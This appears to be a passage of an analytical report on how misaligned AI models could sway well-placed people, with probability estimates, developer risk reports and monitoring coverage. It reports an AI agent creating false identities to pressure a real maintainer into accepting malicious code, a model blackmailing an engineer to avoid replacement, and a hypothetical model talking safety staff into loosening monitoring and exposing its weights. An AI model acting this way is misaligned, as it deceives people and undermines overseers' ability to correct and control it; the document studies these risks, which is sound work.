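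The US government now vets people with security clearances continuously, using automated record checks that alert security staff to possible problems. These checks might catch an arrest or a large debt, but they would probably miss months of conversations with a chatbot at home.

### Expertise, authority and audience

Rare expertise is harder to count because there is no general register of it. For example, the number of people who could make a dangerous virus is uncertain and depends partly on AI. If a model can supply the knowledge, the user no longer has to be an expert and needs only a laboratory and enough practical skill to follow instructions. Even an expert usually needs equipment and materials that other people control.

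Maintainers of widely used software have expertise, access and authority. Open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, may run on millions of computers while one or two volunteers decide which changes to accept. A maintainer who works alone can approve a harmful change without asking anybody, although other programmers may spot it later.

People with formal authority are easier to count because laws define their offices. The US Congress has 535 voting members, but one member can rarely decide anything alone. The US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval, though other people have to carry out the order. Many lesser decisions also rest with one person, such as a plant manager who can postpone a safety inspection.

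A user with an audience can spread a model's influence to people who have never used a chatbot. If a model sways a broadcaster with two million listeners, and one listener in 100,000 acts on what she says, 20 people act. She can do this alone until her employer or platform takes her off the air. People without an established following can sometimes reach a large audience too. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about AI's influence on governments, mentions AI-written Reddit posts that fooled hundreds of thousands of people, including posts by a supposed whistleblower at a food delivery company.

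People who can cause more harm tend to be rarer. The next table shows the expected number of people a model would sway if it tried once with each member of a group.

| Group | People | Swayed, if 1 in 1,000 gives in | Swayed, if 1 in 1 million gives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with more than $1 million | 58 million | 58,000 | 58 |
| People in access at Top Secret level (2019) | 1.25 million | 1,250 | 1.3 |
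| Billionaires | 3,302 | 3.3 | 0.003 |
| Voting members of the US Congress | 535 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| People with more than $100 billion | 19 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |

These estimates are high because some members of every group never talk to a chatbot. A model that very rarely succeeds in influencing users is unlikely to influence anyone in the smallest groups, but it could succeed more often by asking for something less drastic.

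### When an act needs two people

Organisations often protect dangerous equipment by requiring two people to approve its use. If 5,000 people can each act alone and one in 1,000 can be swayed, we should expect five harmful acts. If each act instead needs two people and there are 5,000 pairs, the chance that both members of a pair can be swayed is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, so we should expect 0.005 harmful acts. The chance of at least one falls from 99.3% to 0.5%.

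This calculation assumes that the two people are swayed independently, which is unlikely if the same AI advises both. Suppose an AI tells both operators at a chemical plant that a pressure alarm is faulty. In 99 cases out of 100, its story has an obvious flaw and convinces nobody. In the remaining case, the story convinces one operator in ten. Each operator still has a one in 1,000 chance of being convinced overall. But both hear the same story, so the chance that both believe it is 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 10,000. That is 100 times the chance under independence, and it raises the expected number of acts among 5,000 pairs from 0.005 to 0.5, even if the operators never discuss the alarm.

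In general, if each person gives in with probability p, and the correlation between their responses is ρ, both give in with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

When p is small, p² is tiny, and even a weak correlation makes the second term much larger than the first. The plant example has a correlation of about 0.1. For 5,000 pairs and p at one in 1,000, the results are:

| Correlation within a pair | Expected acts | Chance of at least one |
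|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 1 | 5 | 99.3% |

In the plant example, requiring a third signature makes the act only ten times rarer, because a story good enough to convince the first two operators has a one in ten chance of convincing the third. If the operators responded independently, a third signature would make the act 1,000 times rarer.

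Real operators also talk to each other. A second operator may notice what the first missed, or may trust a colleague who sounds sure. If he asks the same chatbot, he will probably get the same answer and take it as confirmation. Reading the gauge himself would be a better check. Asking another company's model might also help, unless it makes the same mistakes or relies on the same false maintenance record.

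### The attempt to deceive software maintainers

Open-source projects often have a similar safeguard, since one person proposes a change and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. But an AI can write the proposal and pose as several people who support it. On 4 August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, disclosed that an AI agent had tried this on a real maintainer during a test.

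AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents were supposed to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions that targeted real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

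In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several false identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also tried to get other people to run malicious code. One member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment built for such files.

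In its initial investigation, AISI found no resulting harm but judged that the attempts had nearly succeeded in several cases. In October, AISI (2026) stated that the incident had caused no real-world harm.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive people. AISI attributes the deception to the agents' persistence with a hard task. In some runs, mistaken instructions led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going outside the test, but agents also broke the limits when their instructions were correct.

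AISI could not tell whether the agents knew that their targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, looked into this by recreating the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

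The agent seems to have chosen the maintainer for the power to approve the code, not for being easy to fool. The incident is therefore good evidence that a model will sometimes seek out a well-placed person without being told to, at least under these unusual conditions. It is weak evidence about how often such attempts would work, since one refusal is compatible with a success rate of 1% or 50%. Maintainers also know that strangers sometimes submit bad code, while someone who has relied on the same chatbot for a year has less reason to be suspicious of it.

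### Decision-makers who consult chatbots

Evidence about how powerful people use chatbots is mostly anecdotal. The essay on persuasive AIs gives several examples:

- In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network.
- A top US Army general said that he and "Chat" had become "really close lately".
- Rob Ashton, a candidate to lead Canada's New Democratic Party, was caught using ChatGPT to answer questions on Reddit, though his staff may have done it.
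- Many political staffers use AI to summarise bills and prepare for debates.

These examples show that people in or near power have used chatbots, but not how often those people change a decision because of what a chatbot told them. The general, for example, might have been asking for help with his speeches. None of the examples involves a company executive, although executives presumably find chatbots just as convenient for summarising long documents. A chatbot may also influence a decision-maker who never uses one, if her staff used it to write her briefing.

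### Many small slants

According to one essay, an AI that advised a politician could influence her without a single dramatic conversation, because it would be right most of the time and she would do well to trust it. The example is meant to correct the common picture of AI persuasion as a salesman pushing a product.

In the main example, the AI wants a politician to believe that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. It tells her so, and she also hears it from other sources. A think tank report criticising the adviser's record was fabricated with AI, as were some of the angry emails from voters. When she asks for evidence on the other side, the AI gives her the weakest arguments. She also remembers ignoring its warning about an infrastructure bill, which cost her state $40 million.

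This example involves fabrication, but true statements can also be enough to mislead someone. Suppose there are 20 equally strong facts about whether to approve a new dam, ten on each side. An official who read them all would be undecided. Instead, she reads a summary of ten and assumes it is a fair sample. Each fact shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 towards the side it supports. If six facts favour the dam and four oppose it, her odds in favour of approval become 1.5² to 1, making her 69% confident that she should approve it. With seven in favour and three against, she would be 84% confident.

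One such summary wouldn't prove that the model was biased, because a model that picked ten of the 20 facts at random would about a third of the time pick at least six that favoured the dam. The official hasn't converted to anything either, since she had to approve or reject the dam anyway.

Small slants could therefore have large effects even if no user responds strongly to them. If 5,000 officials each make 20 close decisions a year, and slanted summaries change 5% of those decisions, 5,000 decisions would change each year.

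### Whether rivals, staff and institutions would notice

One objection is that powerful people don't decide alone. A minister has rivals who look for her mistakes and civil servants who know the subject. Courts and journalists may examine the decision later. Someone who had read all 20 facts about the dam could tell her which ones the summary left out.

The essay gives reasons to doubt that this would be enough. Staff and rivals may use the same AI, and it may also filter what the minister reads. People often keep false beliefs when others try to correct them, and the essay cites tobacco executives who long maintained that smoking was safe. A competing AI might expose the first AI, but it might also collude with it or never see the false claim. Officials who insisted on checking everything would work more slowly than those who trusted the AI, and might lose out to them.

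The tobacco example is weak because the executives had a strong financial reason to deny the evidence. The point about shared tools is better. Five advisers who have all read the same summary provide much less of a check than five who have read different sources, for the same reason that two operators who use the same AI provide less protection than two who work without it.

The essay also assumes that AIs outperform people at every job that can be done remotely, try hard to persuade, and may collude, and that nobody has put safeguards in place. Even then, it predicts that they would persuade most people only of things that are "slightly crazy". The essay makes a plausible case that such influence could happen, but it has no data on how often advisers or rivals would catch it.

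A slant that is invisible in one summary can be obvious across many. If an auditor compared 100 summaries like the one about the dam with their sources, the summaries would average six favourable facts instead of five, a difference almost nine times as large as chance would typically produce. This comparison works only if the model slants most of its summaries. If it slanted only those on one subject, or for one minister, the auditor would have to know which subject or minister to check.

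Institutions are also better at checking slow, public decisions than fast or secret ones. Opponents of a dam usually have months to find facts that a summary left out. A commander with ten minutes to decide whether a radar signal is an attack may have only the summary, and nobody can undo the decision after missiles are launched.

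## Staff and contractors of AI developers

A misaligned model would have a particular reason to influence the people who build and test it. This group is tiny compared with the public, but its members use the newest models before anyone else, often for much of the working day. Some can also change a model's training, judge whether it has passed a safety test, or control the computers it runs on.

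### Who uses unreleased models

The largest AI companies employ thousands of people. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, describes how the company's staff used a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, for research, training other models, security and safeguards before it went to only a small set of customers. By the summer, Claude models were writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its production software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

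Some models never reach the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic did not plan to release a model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. Model 2 had not been through all of Anthropic's pre-release tests. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic reviews models before its staff start using them, and that it first tried Model 2 in places with better controls. But this review is much shorter than the one before a public release and consists mostly of discussions among senior people. Staff therefore tend to start using a new model when its developer knows least about it.

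Staff also use versions with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a version of Claude Opus trained to refuse fewer requests, which researchers need to test dangerous capabilities. In open-ended conversations, this version was more likely than the ordinary one to describe itself as feeling constrained by its safety obligations, which might move a sympathetic tester. Its scores for deception and self-preservation were slightly higher than usual but still very low. Anthropic does not generally use such versions for everyday advice.

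A model deployed inside a company may be able to cause harm without influencing anyone. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions it was worried about, because the model already worked as an autonomous agent on the company's systems. This makes persuasion less important than for a chatbot that can only talk. But Mythos Preview did not have permission to manage access controls, the settings that determine who can use what, and some employees presumably did. An employee can also choose to ignore a warning sign, which may be enough help for a model to carry out a harmful action.

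### The 50,000 contractors

AI companies pay large numbers of outside workers to talk with models and rate their answers, and use the ratings in training. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through such feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. They produced around 133 million exchanges, an average of roughly 2,700 each, or about eight a day. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors vetted them, and many could not have screened out even fairly unsophisticated attackers.

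Anthropic disclosed these numbers because its filters against biological weapons had not been running on the platforms. It was worried that contractors might misuse a model, rather than be influenced by one. The company had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent in that period for harmful biological content. Staff then read the most suspicious conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. A search for manipulation would also have to check the model's messages. Most of the conversations were short, which is somewhat reassuring.

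Most contractors have little power over a model. If all 50,000 contractors contributed equally, each would supply 0.002% of the exchanges, so one person's biased ratings would hardly affect training. But a contractor can sometimes get more access than the job allows. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that gives software access to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They did not get any model's weights or any customer data, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nothing suggests that a model persuaded them to do this, but a model that persuaded a contractor might have been able to use the same flaw.

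### Bribes, threats, arguments and lies

Dassanayake and colleagues divide the ways a model could influence an employee into incentives, persuasion and deception. They split incentives into rewards (inducement) and threats (coercion). The examples here are invented.

| Method | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inducement | The model offers a reward | It promises an engineer a share of future profits for a password |
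| Coercion | The model makes a threat | It threatens to reveal a researcher's affair unless he restores its access |
| Persuasion | The model changes beliefs or values through arguments or emotional appeals | It convinces a tester that an experiment is too cruel to run |
| Deception | The model creates a false belief by lying or leaving things out | It tells the security team that a suspicious file transfer was a routine backup |

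The best-known evidence concerns coercion. In a simulated test cited by Dassanayake and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of scenarios to avoid being replaced. Anthropic now believes that its models learned this behaviour during pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, and that later training did not suppress it enough. The test shows that a model will sometimes make a threat, but not whether a real engineer would give in.

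Bribery and blackmail have a serious drawback for a model, because the employee knows that something is wrong and can report it. A deceived employee may report nothing, since she thinks she is doing her job. Deception also doesn't require anyone to be greedy, frightened or disloyal, so it seems the most likely of the four to work on an ordinary employee.

Dassanayake and colleagues also describe a slower approach, in which a model earns a safety team's trust by doing useful research. It then asks for wider access so that it can work faster. When researchers hesitate to turn off some of the monitoring, it points to its good record and to the suffering that delay might cause. Several people come to support its requests, each believing that this will make AI safer. Eventually they let it examine its own weights for what it calls a safety test. Dassanayake and colleagues argue that such a change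 in a team's beliefs is harder to undo than a software flaw is to patch.

A campaign like this would take skills that current models may lack. Anthropic judged in April that Mythos Preview probably could not act coherently and secretly over several months. But a model might not need a plan. If every copy tends slightly to argue for more access, staff will hear the same argument from all of them.

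The hardest case for a company is an employee who sincerely campaigns for a model's release. Dassanayake and colleagues take no position on whether models have moral rights. A misaligned model could use a bad argument or a good one, and an employee could reach the same view without a model's encouragement. A company that treated all concern for AI welfare as a sign of manipulation would silence people who might be right.

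### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

The closest real case happened at Google in 2022. Blake Lemoine, a software engineer in the company's Responsible AI organisation, had begun testing an unreleased conversational model called LaMDA in autumn 2021 to see whether it would produce discriminatory or hateful language. Over months of conversation, he came to believe that it was sentient.

In April 2022 Lemoine shared a document making this case with executives. Google looked into his claims and rejected them. He then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and took his concerns outside the company. Google put him on paid leave in June for breaking its confidentiality rules. Before he lost access to his account, he emailed about 200 colleagues and asked them to take good care of LaMDA while he was away. No one replied. The Washington Post published his story that month, and he posted an edited transcript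 of his conversations with LaMDA online. Google dismissed him in July.

There is no good evidence that LaMDA was pursuing an aim of its own. Google had trained it to give sensible and interesting replies, and Lemoine's questions often invited the answers he got. For example, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and it agreed.

Lemoine could talk to an unreleased model for as long as he liked, write to senior people and go to the press. He thought Google should ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it, but he could not make the company do so, and he had no power to set the model free. There is no public evidence that he tried to copy its weights. An equally convinced employee who helped run the computers that stored the weights might have been able to do more, although companies can require two people to approve access to weights.

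Technical knowledge didn't protect Lemoine, even though testing the model was his job. But it may have helped protect his colleagues, who could talk to the same model and read the same transcript without agreeing with him. His case doesn't give a success rate, because nobody outside Google knows how many employees had long conversations with LaMDA. Cases like his are also the easiest to notice, because he made his beliefs public, while an employee whom a model had persuaded to stay quiet might never be discovered.

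### Staff influence in developers' risk reports

Anthropic's public reports on misalignment risk have given staff influence a minor role. A pilot report by Anthropic (2025) on Claude Opus 4 did not mention it when discussing sabotage of safety research or hidden weaknesses in code. In February 2026, Anthropic added social engineering, which means tricking people into helping with an attack, as a possible contributing factor in both. The April update kept that wording. It lists six ways in which Mythos Preview could contribute to serious harm:

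1. It does safety research badly on purpose, in many small ways.
2. It sabotages a few important pieces of safety research.
3. It leaves hidden weaknesses in code that later models could exploit.
4. It corrupts the training data of later models.
5. It copies its weights to an outside computer and runs itself there.
6. It runs an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company.

In the second case, the model might convince staff that a suspicious result was normal and not worth investigating. In the third, it might give engineers an innocent explanation for suspicious code. The list doesn't include influence over staff as a separate route, and the April update doesn't mention it for the other four routes, although a helpful employee would make it easier to copy the weights.

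The August 2026 report revisited the eight routes from the February report, which include sabotage of research at other AI companies and of government decisions. None of the eight specifically covers influencing staff. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but Axios reported that this was because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

This role may be too minor, because staff are both possible targets and the people the reports count on to catch the model. In February, for example, Anthropic expected informal monitoring to work especially well against targeted sabotage, because researchers usually watch what the model does in its most important tasks. It also planned to reconsider its conclusions if fewer than 25 technical staff could see what a model was doing in a setting where one of the routes applied. A model that could talk staff out of their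 suspicions would weaken this safeguard for several routes.

If staff accept a model's explanations for suspicious behavior, they could become much less likely to investigate sabotage. Anthropic argues that catching even a small share of sabotage attempts would probably be enough, because staff would then look for the rest. As a rough illustration, suppose a model makes ten attempts and each has a 20% chance of looking suspicious to someone. The chance that at least one does is 89%. If staff accept the model's explanation half the time, the chance that they investigate at least one attempt falls to 65%. If they accept it nine times in ten, it falls to 18%.

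The April update also considers a model that is misaligned only in unusual contexts. Such a model would be most dangerous if those contexts were also good opportunities to cause harm, which Anthropic calls "rare, but possible". Suppose that one work session in 10,000 triggers the bad behaviour, one in 10,000 offers a good opportunity, and the two are unrelated. Both would occur in one session in 100 million, or about once every 1,000 days at 100,000 sessions a day. If the bad behaviour were ten times as common when there was a good opportunity, they would coincide about once every 100 days. Such a link is plausible, since a tense late-night conversation about whether to shut a model down is both an unusual context and an important moment.

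Monitoring of conversations also seems weaker than monitoring of actions. According to thezvi, Anthropic's automated monitors concentrate on agents that use tools, for instance to edit files or run programs. They also sample 0.02% of all traffic, or one part in 5,000, and leave out some uses unrelated to coding, though Anthropic logs most of these. thezvi concludes that the monitors would presumably miss an attempt to persuade a user in a step where the model used no tool. A monitor that read one message in 5,000 at random would have about a 6% chance of reading any part of a 300-message attempt to persuade someone. Staff could still search the logs later if they became suspicious.

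Less is public about how other developers treat the problem. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's summary of that work, *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), METR found that agents could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but not make them very robust. The assessment left out "indirect undermining" of human control, which would seem to include persuading staff, so we can probably learn little about that risk from the finding.

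### What protects staff and what exposes them

Staff have several advantages over the public. They know that a chatbot can produce a moving account of its feelings because its training data includes many such accounts, and that models sometimes deceive people. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) relays an Axios report based on at least 24 sources, some of whom described models that hid their reasoning and invented cover stories. People who have caught a model doing this are likely to be more careful next time. But one researcher expected models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully".

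Colleagues are probably the best protection. A researcher who wants to turn off a safeguard usually has to explain why to people who know the subject, and one sceptic may be enough to stop it. This works less well if the whole team relies on the same model.

Staff are also exposed in ways that the public is not. Users have good reason to stop checking a model that is right nearly every time. Model 2 found the cause of 62.8% of a set of past technical problems at Anthropic, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The set excluded problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably. An engineer who has spent two days on a problem and then gets the answer from a model in ten minutes will be inclined to trust its next answer too, and may not have time to check it. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that the complexity of the work makes this worse, because a model may understand a system better than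 the person overseeing it.

Competition gives staff a motive to believe reassuring explanations. If a worrying test result would delay a release by a month while a rival catches up, a team will be glad to hear that the test was faulty. Novara Media reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, has written that the company understands the stakes but is "locked in a race to get there first". People who believe that AI could either cure diseases or kill everyone may also respond more strongly than others to arguments about the stakes.

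A model that works inside a company can identify who already has doubts. Anthropic noted in 2025 that its habit of debating decisions in writing makes Claude more likely to encounter arguments against them. In August 2026, the company gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and asked it to review a draft of the company's risk report. The model concluded that the decision to raise the risk rating had been "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. A slightly better argument for one side might settle a dispute like that.

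The model behaved well here. It pointed out its own conflict of interest and criticised one section as more reassuring than the evidence justified, and Anthropic published the criticism. But a misaligned model could have used the same assignment to help whichever side suited its aims.

Whether staff are easier or harder to influence than the public probably depends on the request. An experienced engineer is less likely than most people to believe that a chatbot has fallen in love with her, but she may be more likely to believe a false explanation of a software error, because she often asks for such explanations and most of them are true.

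### At least one person in 5,000

Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees and a model tries once to influence each of them. The table shows the chance that at least one gives in, if each decides independently. It also shows this chance for 100 people in especially important positions and for 50,000 contractors.

| Success rate | 100 key staff | 5,000 employees | 50,000 contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
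| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

A success rate that would produce many cases among a billion users might therefore produce none among a developer's staff. At one in a million, the chance of even one case among 5,000 employees is only 0.5%. Influence over staff is a serious risk only if the success rate is much higher or the model gets many chances. If each month, each employee has a one in 10,000 chance of giving in, and the months are independent, the chance of at least one case in a year is 99.8%.

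Which column of the table applies also depends on the request. Almost any employee could leak an internal document. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that most of its technical staff could collect a substantial amount of sensitive information without being blocked. Far fewer could approve a release or change the monitoring system, so the figures for 100 people are more accurate for those requests.

We can't use persuasion trials with the public to estimate how often an AI would succeed in influencing staff, because staff talk with stronger models, for months instead of minutes, and about their own work. Staff also know more about AI, so the trials could overestimate or underestimate the rate.

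The trials would be too small even if staff were exactly like the public. If none of 10,000 participants complied with a dangerous request, the rule of three would still give a 95% upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the compliance rate. At that rate, there would be a 78% chance of at least one of 5,000 employees complying.

A developer could test its own staff, as many companies already do with fake phishing emails. Suppose a developer with 5,000 employees had a model try to talk 500 of them, chosen at random, into breaking a security rule, and all 500 refused. As many as 28 of the 5,000 might still have agreed if asked, because the sample would miss all 28 about 5% of the time. Testing all 5,000 would remove this uncertainty, but only for one request on one day. Employees would also soon hear about the test and be more careful, at least for a while.

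## Whether susceptible people and well-placed people are the same people

The most dangerous user for a model to influence is both extremely susceptible and able to cause grave harm. If a model has N users, the expected number of such people is

N × P(susceptible) × P(well placed) × k.

The two probabilities are the shares of users who are susceptible and who are well-placed, and k corrects for any link between the two traits. This factor is the share of well-placed users who are susceptible, divided by the share of all users who are. It is 1 if the traits are independent, and 0.5 if well-placed users are half as likely as users in general to be susceptible.

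Suppose that one in 10,000 of 1.2 billion users is extremely susceptible and one in 100,000 is well placed. Nobody has measured either rate, so these are illustrations. At these rates, there would be 120,000 susceptible people, 12,000 well-placed people and an expected 1.2 × k people who are both. The table shows what happens when k or either rate changes tenfold.

| Susceptible | Well placed | Both, if k = 0.1 | Both, if k = 1 | Both, if k = 10 |
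|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.2 | 12 | 120 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.012 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 | 12 | 120 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 0.12 | 1.2 |

With the rates in the top row, the chance that at least one such person exists is about 11% if k is 0.1, 70% if k is 1, and almost 100% if k is 10. If k and both rates could each be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the expected number could be from 0.0012 to 1,200. An error in k changes the expected number as much as an equal error in either rate, and nobody seems to have estimated k directly.

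### Why an ordinary correlation says little about k

The correlation between being susceptible and being well placed can be tiny across a whole population even when k is large. This makes it hard to estimate k by checking whether powerful people are easier or harder to persuade than everyone else. With the rates in the top row and k at 10, the correlation would be about 0.0003. A survey of 10,000 people couldn't distinguish that from zero, and probably wouldn't include any well-placed people.

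A weak correlation can also imply a large k. Suppose that susceptibility and leverage both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.1 between them. Each would explain only 1% of the variation in the other, which most researchers would call negligible. But k would be about 5, or about 0.14 if the correlation were −0.1, because a small shift in the average of a bell curve greatly changes how many people are far out in its tail.

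The most powerful people may also differ in susceptibility from people who are merely senior. A typical manager might be slightly harder to fool than a typical employee, while a founder with nobody above him might be much easier to fool because he rarely hears disagreement. Such founders are too few to affect the overall correlation between seniority and susceptibility.

### Experiments on elites and the public

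Political scientists sometimes run the same experiment on ordinary people and on elites such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. In 2022 Joshua Kertzer compared the two groups' responses to 162 treatments from 26 studies. After he corrected for the number of comparisons, only 19 treatments (12%) had significantly different effects on the two groups. This suggests that power and political experience don't make people much harder to influence.

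But two groups will also look alike if neither responds. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, found that only 28 treatments had a clear effect on the public and only 30 on elites. When they left out placebos and other unsuitable comparisons and combined similar ones, the two groups differed in 21 of 90 cases (23%). Among treatments that clearly affected both groups, the two differed in 63% of cases. Selection may explain part of that increase, because studies precise enough to detect both effects are also more likely to detect a difference between them.

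These percentages don't show which group moved further. In one study, ordinary people expected voters to reject candidates who supported political violence, while elites, if anything, thought violence might help a candidate. In a study of lobbying, experienced members of parliament did worse than students.

Many of the elite samples were also small, and all of these results are averages. Even if elites and the public had the same average response, k could still be 0.1 or 10.

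### Money, education and fraud

Research on fraud victims has the advantage of studying people who were actually deceived. The NASD Investor Education Foundation's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006) compared 165 victims of investment or lottery fraud with 150 randomly chosen people over 45. The researchers had confirmed that every victim lost at least $1,000, which was important because only 20% to 60% admitted it, depending on how the interviewer asked.

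| Characteristic | Non-victims | Investment fraud victims |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to questions about finance | 41% | 58% |
| College degree | 37% | 69% |
| Income under $30,000 | 44% | 26% |
| Recent job loss | 9% | 23% |
| Serious illness or injury | 36% | 52% |

If these samples were representative, k for college graduates and investment fraud would be 69/37, or about 1.8. But lottery fraud victims lived alone more often than non-victims and answered only 32% of the finance questions correctly. They also had less education than non-victims, so k for graduates and lottery fraud would be below 1. Whether education seems to protect people therefore depends on the type of fraud.

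The researchers also analysed 128 recorded calls in which fraudsters spoke to investigators posing as elderly customers. The fraudsters used an average of nearly nine persuasion tactics per call and changed their pitch to suit the person. One possible reason knowledgeable people fall for investment fraud is that a fraudster can praise their expertise, making them embarrassed to ask basic questions. A chatbot could flatter a senior engineer in the same way.

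Some of the difference comes from exposure, because people need money to invest before they can lose it to investment fraud. *Profiling Victims of Investment Fraud* (Deliema, Shadel and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this by comparing 214 victims with 813 other investors. The victims were older, more often male, traded more often and bought more investments through unsolicited calls and "free lunch" seminars. In what appears to be the same survey, AARP, an American organisation for older people, found that 58% of victims received at least one investment sales call a month, compared with 32% of other investors. A chatbot already talks to all its users, rich and poor, so the k that matters here is probably closer to 1 than these fraud figures suggest.

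Two newer surveys asked people whether they would invest in something that promised a guaranteed, risk-free return of 25% a year, which no honest investment can offer. *Confident you can detect financial fraud?* (Fontes, Valdes and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,004 US adults. About 74% of those earning over $100,000 said they would definitely or probably invest, compared with 58% of those earning under $50,000. But 10% of the richer group said they had lost money to fraud in the past year, compared with 19% of the poorer group. People with no savings might turn down the offer without suspecting fraud, and richer people may check an offer more carefully before they pay.

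The FINRA Foundation, the successor to the NASD foundation, asked 2,861 investors a similar question and found a gap of only four points between the same income groups. Knowledge seemed to help, since 36% of the most knowledgeable investors would have invested, compared with 49% of the least. Other FINRA Foundation research found that people with low financial literacy were more likely to lose money to a fraudster. That fits the 2006 results for lottery fraud but not those for investment fraud, whose victims knew more about finance than non-victims.

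These studies imply values of k between about 0.5 and 2 for income and education. But ordinary fraud is common (14% of the people Fontes and colleagues surveyed said they had lost money to it within a year), so k could be very different for the most susceptible one person in 10,000.

Age could also raise k, because people tend to be richest late in life, when cognitive decline is most common. The FINRA Foundation's *Financial Fraud in the United States* reports that among Americans targeted by fraudsters, those aged 65 or over are 34% more likely to lose money than those in their forties. If people aged 65 or over made up 20% of all adults but 60% of wealthy ones, and everyone younger were as likely to lose money when targeted as people in their forties, k for wealthy people would be only about 1.13.

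Severe cognitive decline could have a much larger effect in a few cases, such as a man with dementia who still controls the family company. But research on cognitive decline and scams is mixed, and it doesn't show how often people with severe decline keep control of large fortunes.

### Selection, experience and advisers

Organisations try to keep people with poor judgement out of powerful jobs, which should lower k. The best evidence comes from Sweden, where Keloharju, Knüpfer and Tåg (2020), in *CEO Health*, found that healthier people were more likely to become chief executives and those in poor health were more likely to leave the job. The researchers had data on hospital stays, outpatient treatment and prescriptions (Board Agenda, 2020). The Stockholm School of Economics' *CEO health and corporate governance* (2021) adds that boards choose people who are healthier than other highly skilled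 professionals, especially in mental health.

This probably makes k less than 1 for delusions, at least in companies with an independent board. But after their appointment, chief executives' health develops much like other executives', so selection doesn't stop them from becoming ill later. In smaller firms, a one standard deviation decline in a chief executive's mental health was associated with 6% worse company performance, which suggests that some stay in charge long enough to affect the business. A founder who owns most of the shares may be impossible to remove. Most people with mental health problems aren't unusually easy to persuade, so health is only a rough guide to susceptibility.

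Experience offers some protection against bad advice from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they thought came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
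|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions reduced the most experienced radiologists' accuracy by 37 points, about 60% of the drop among the least experienced. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes another simulation, in which more training cut the odds of being misled by a factor of about 11, but only 20 trainee doctors took part. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior doctors and non-specialists more often agree with an AI when it is wrong. It adds that the AI's explanations of its reasoning don't reliably help and sometimes make people trust a wrong answer more.

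These experiments resemble the way a model might mislead an engineer about a faulty sensor more closely than fraud research does. They suggest that experts are harder to mislead within their own field, but far from immune. Rich or senior people also make many decisions outside their field, and a surgeon deciding whether to buy cryptocurrency may know nothing about it.

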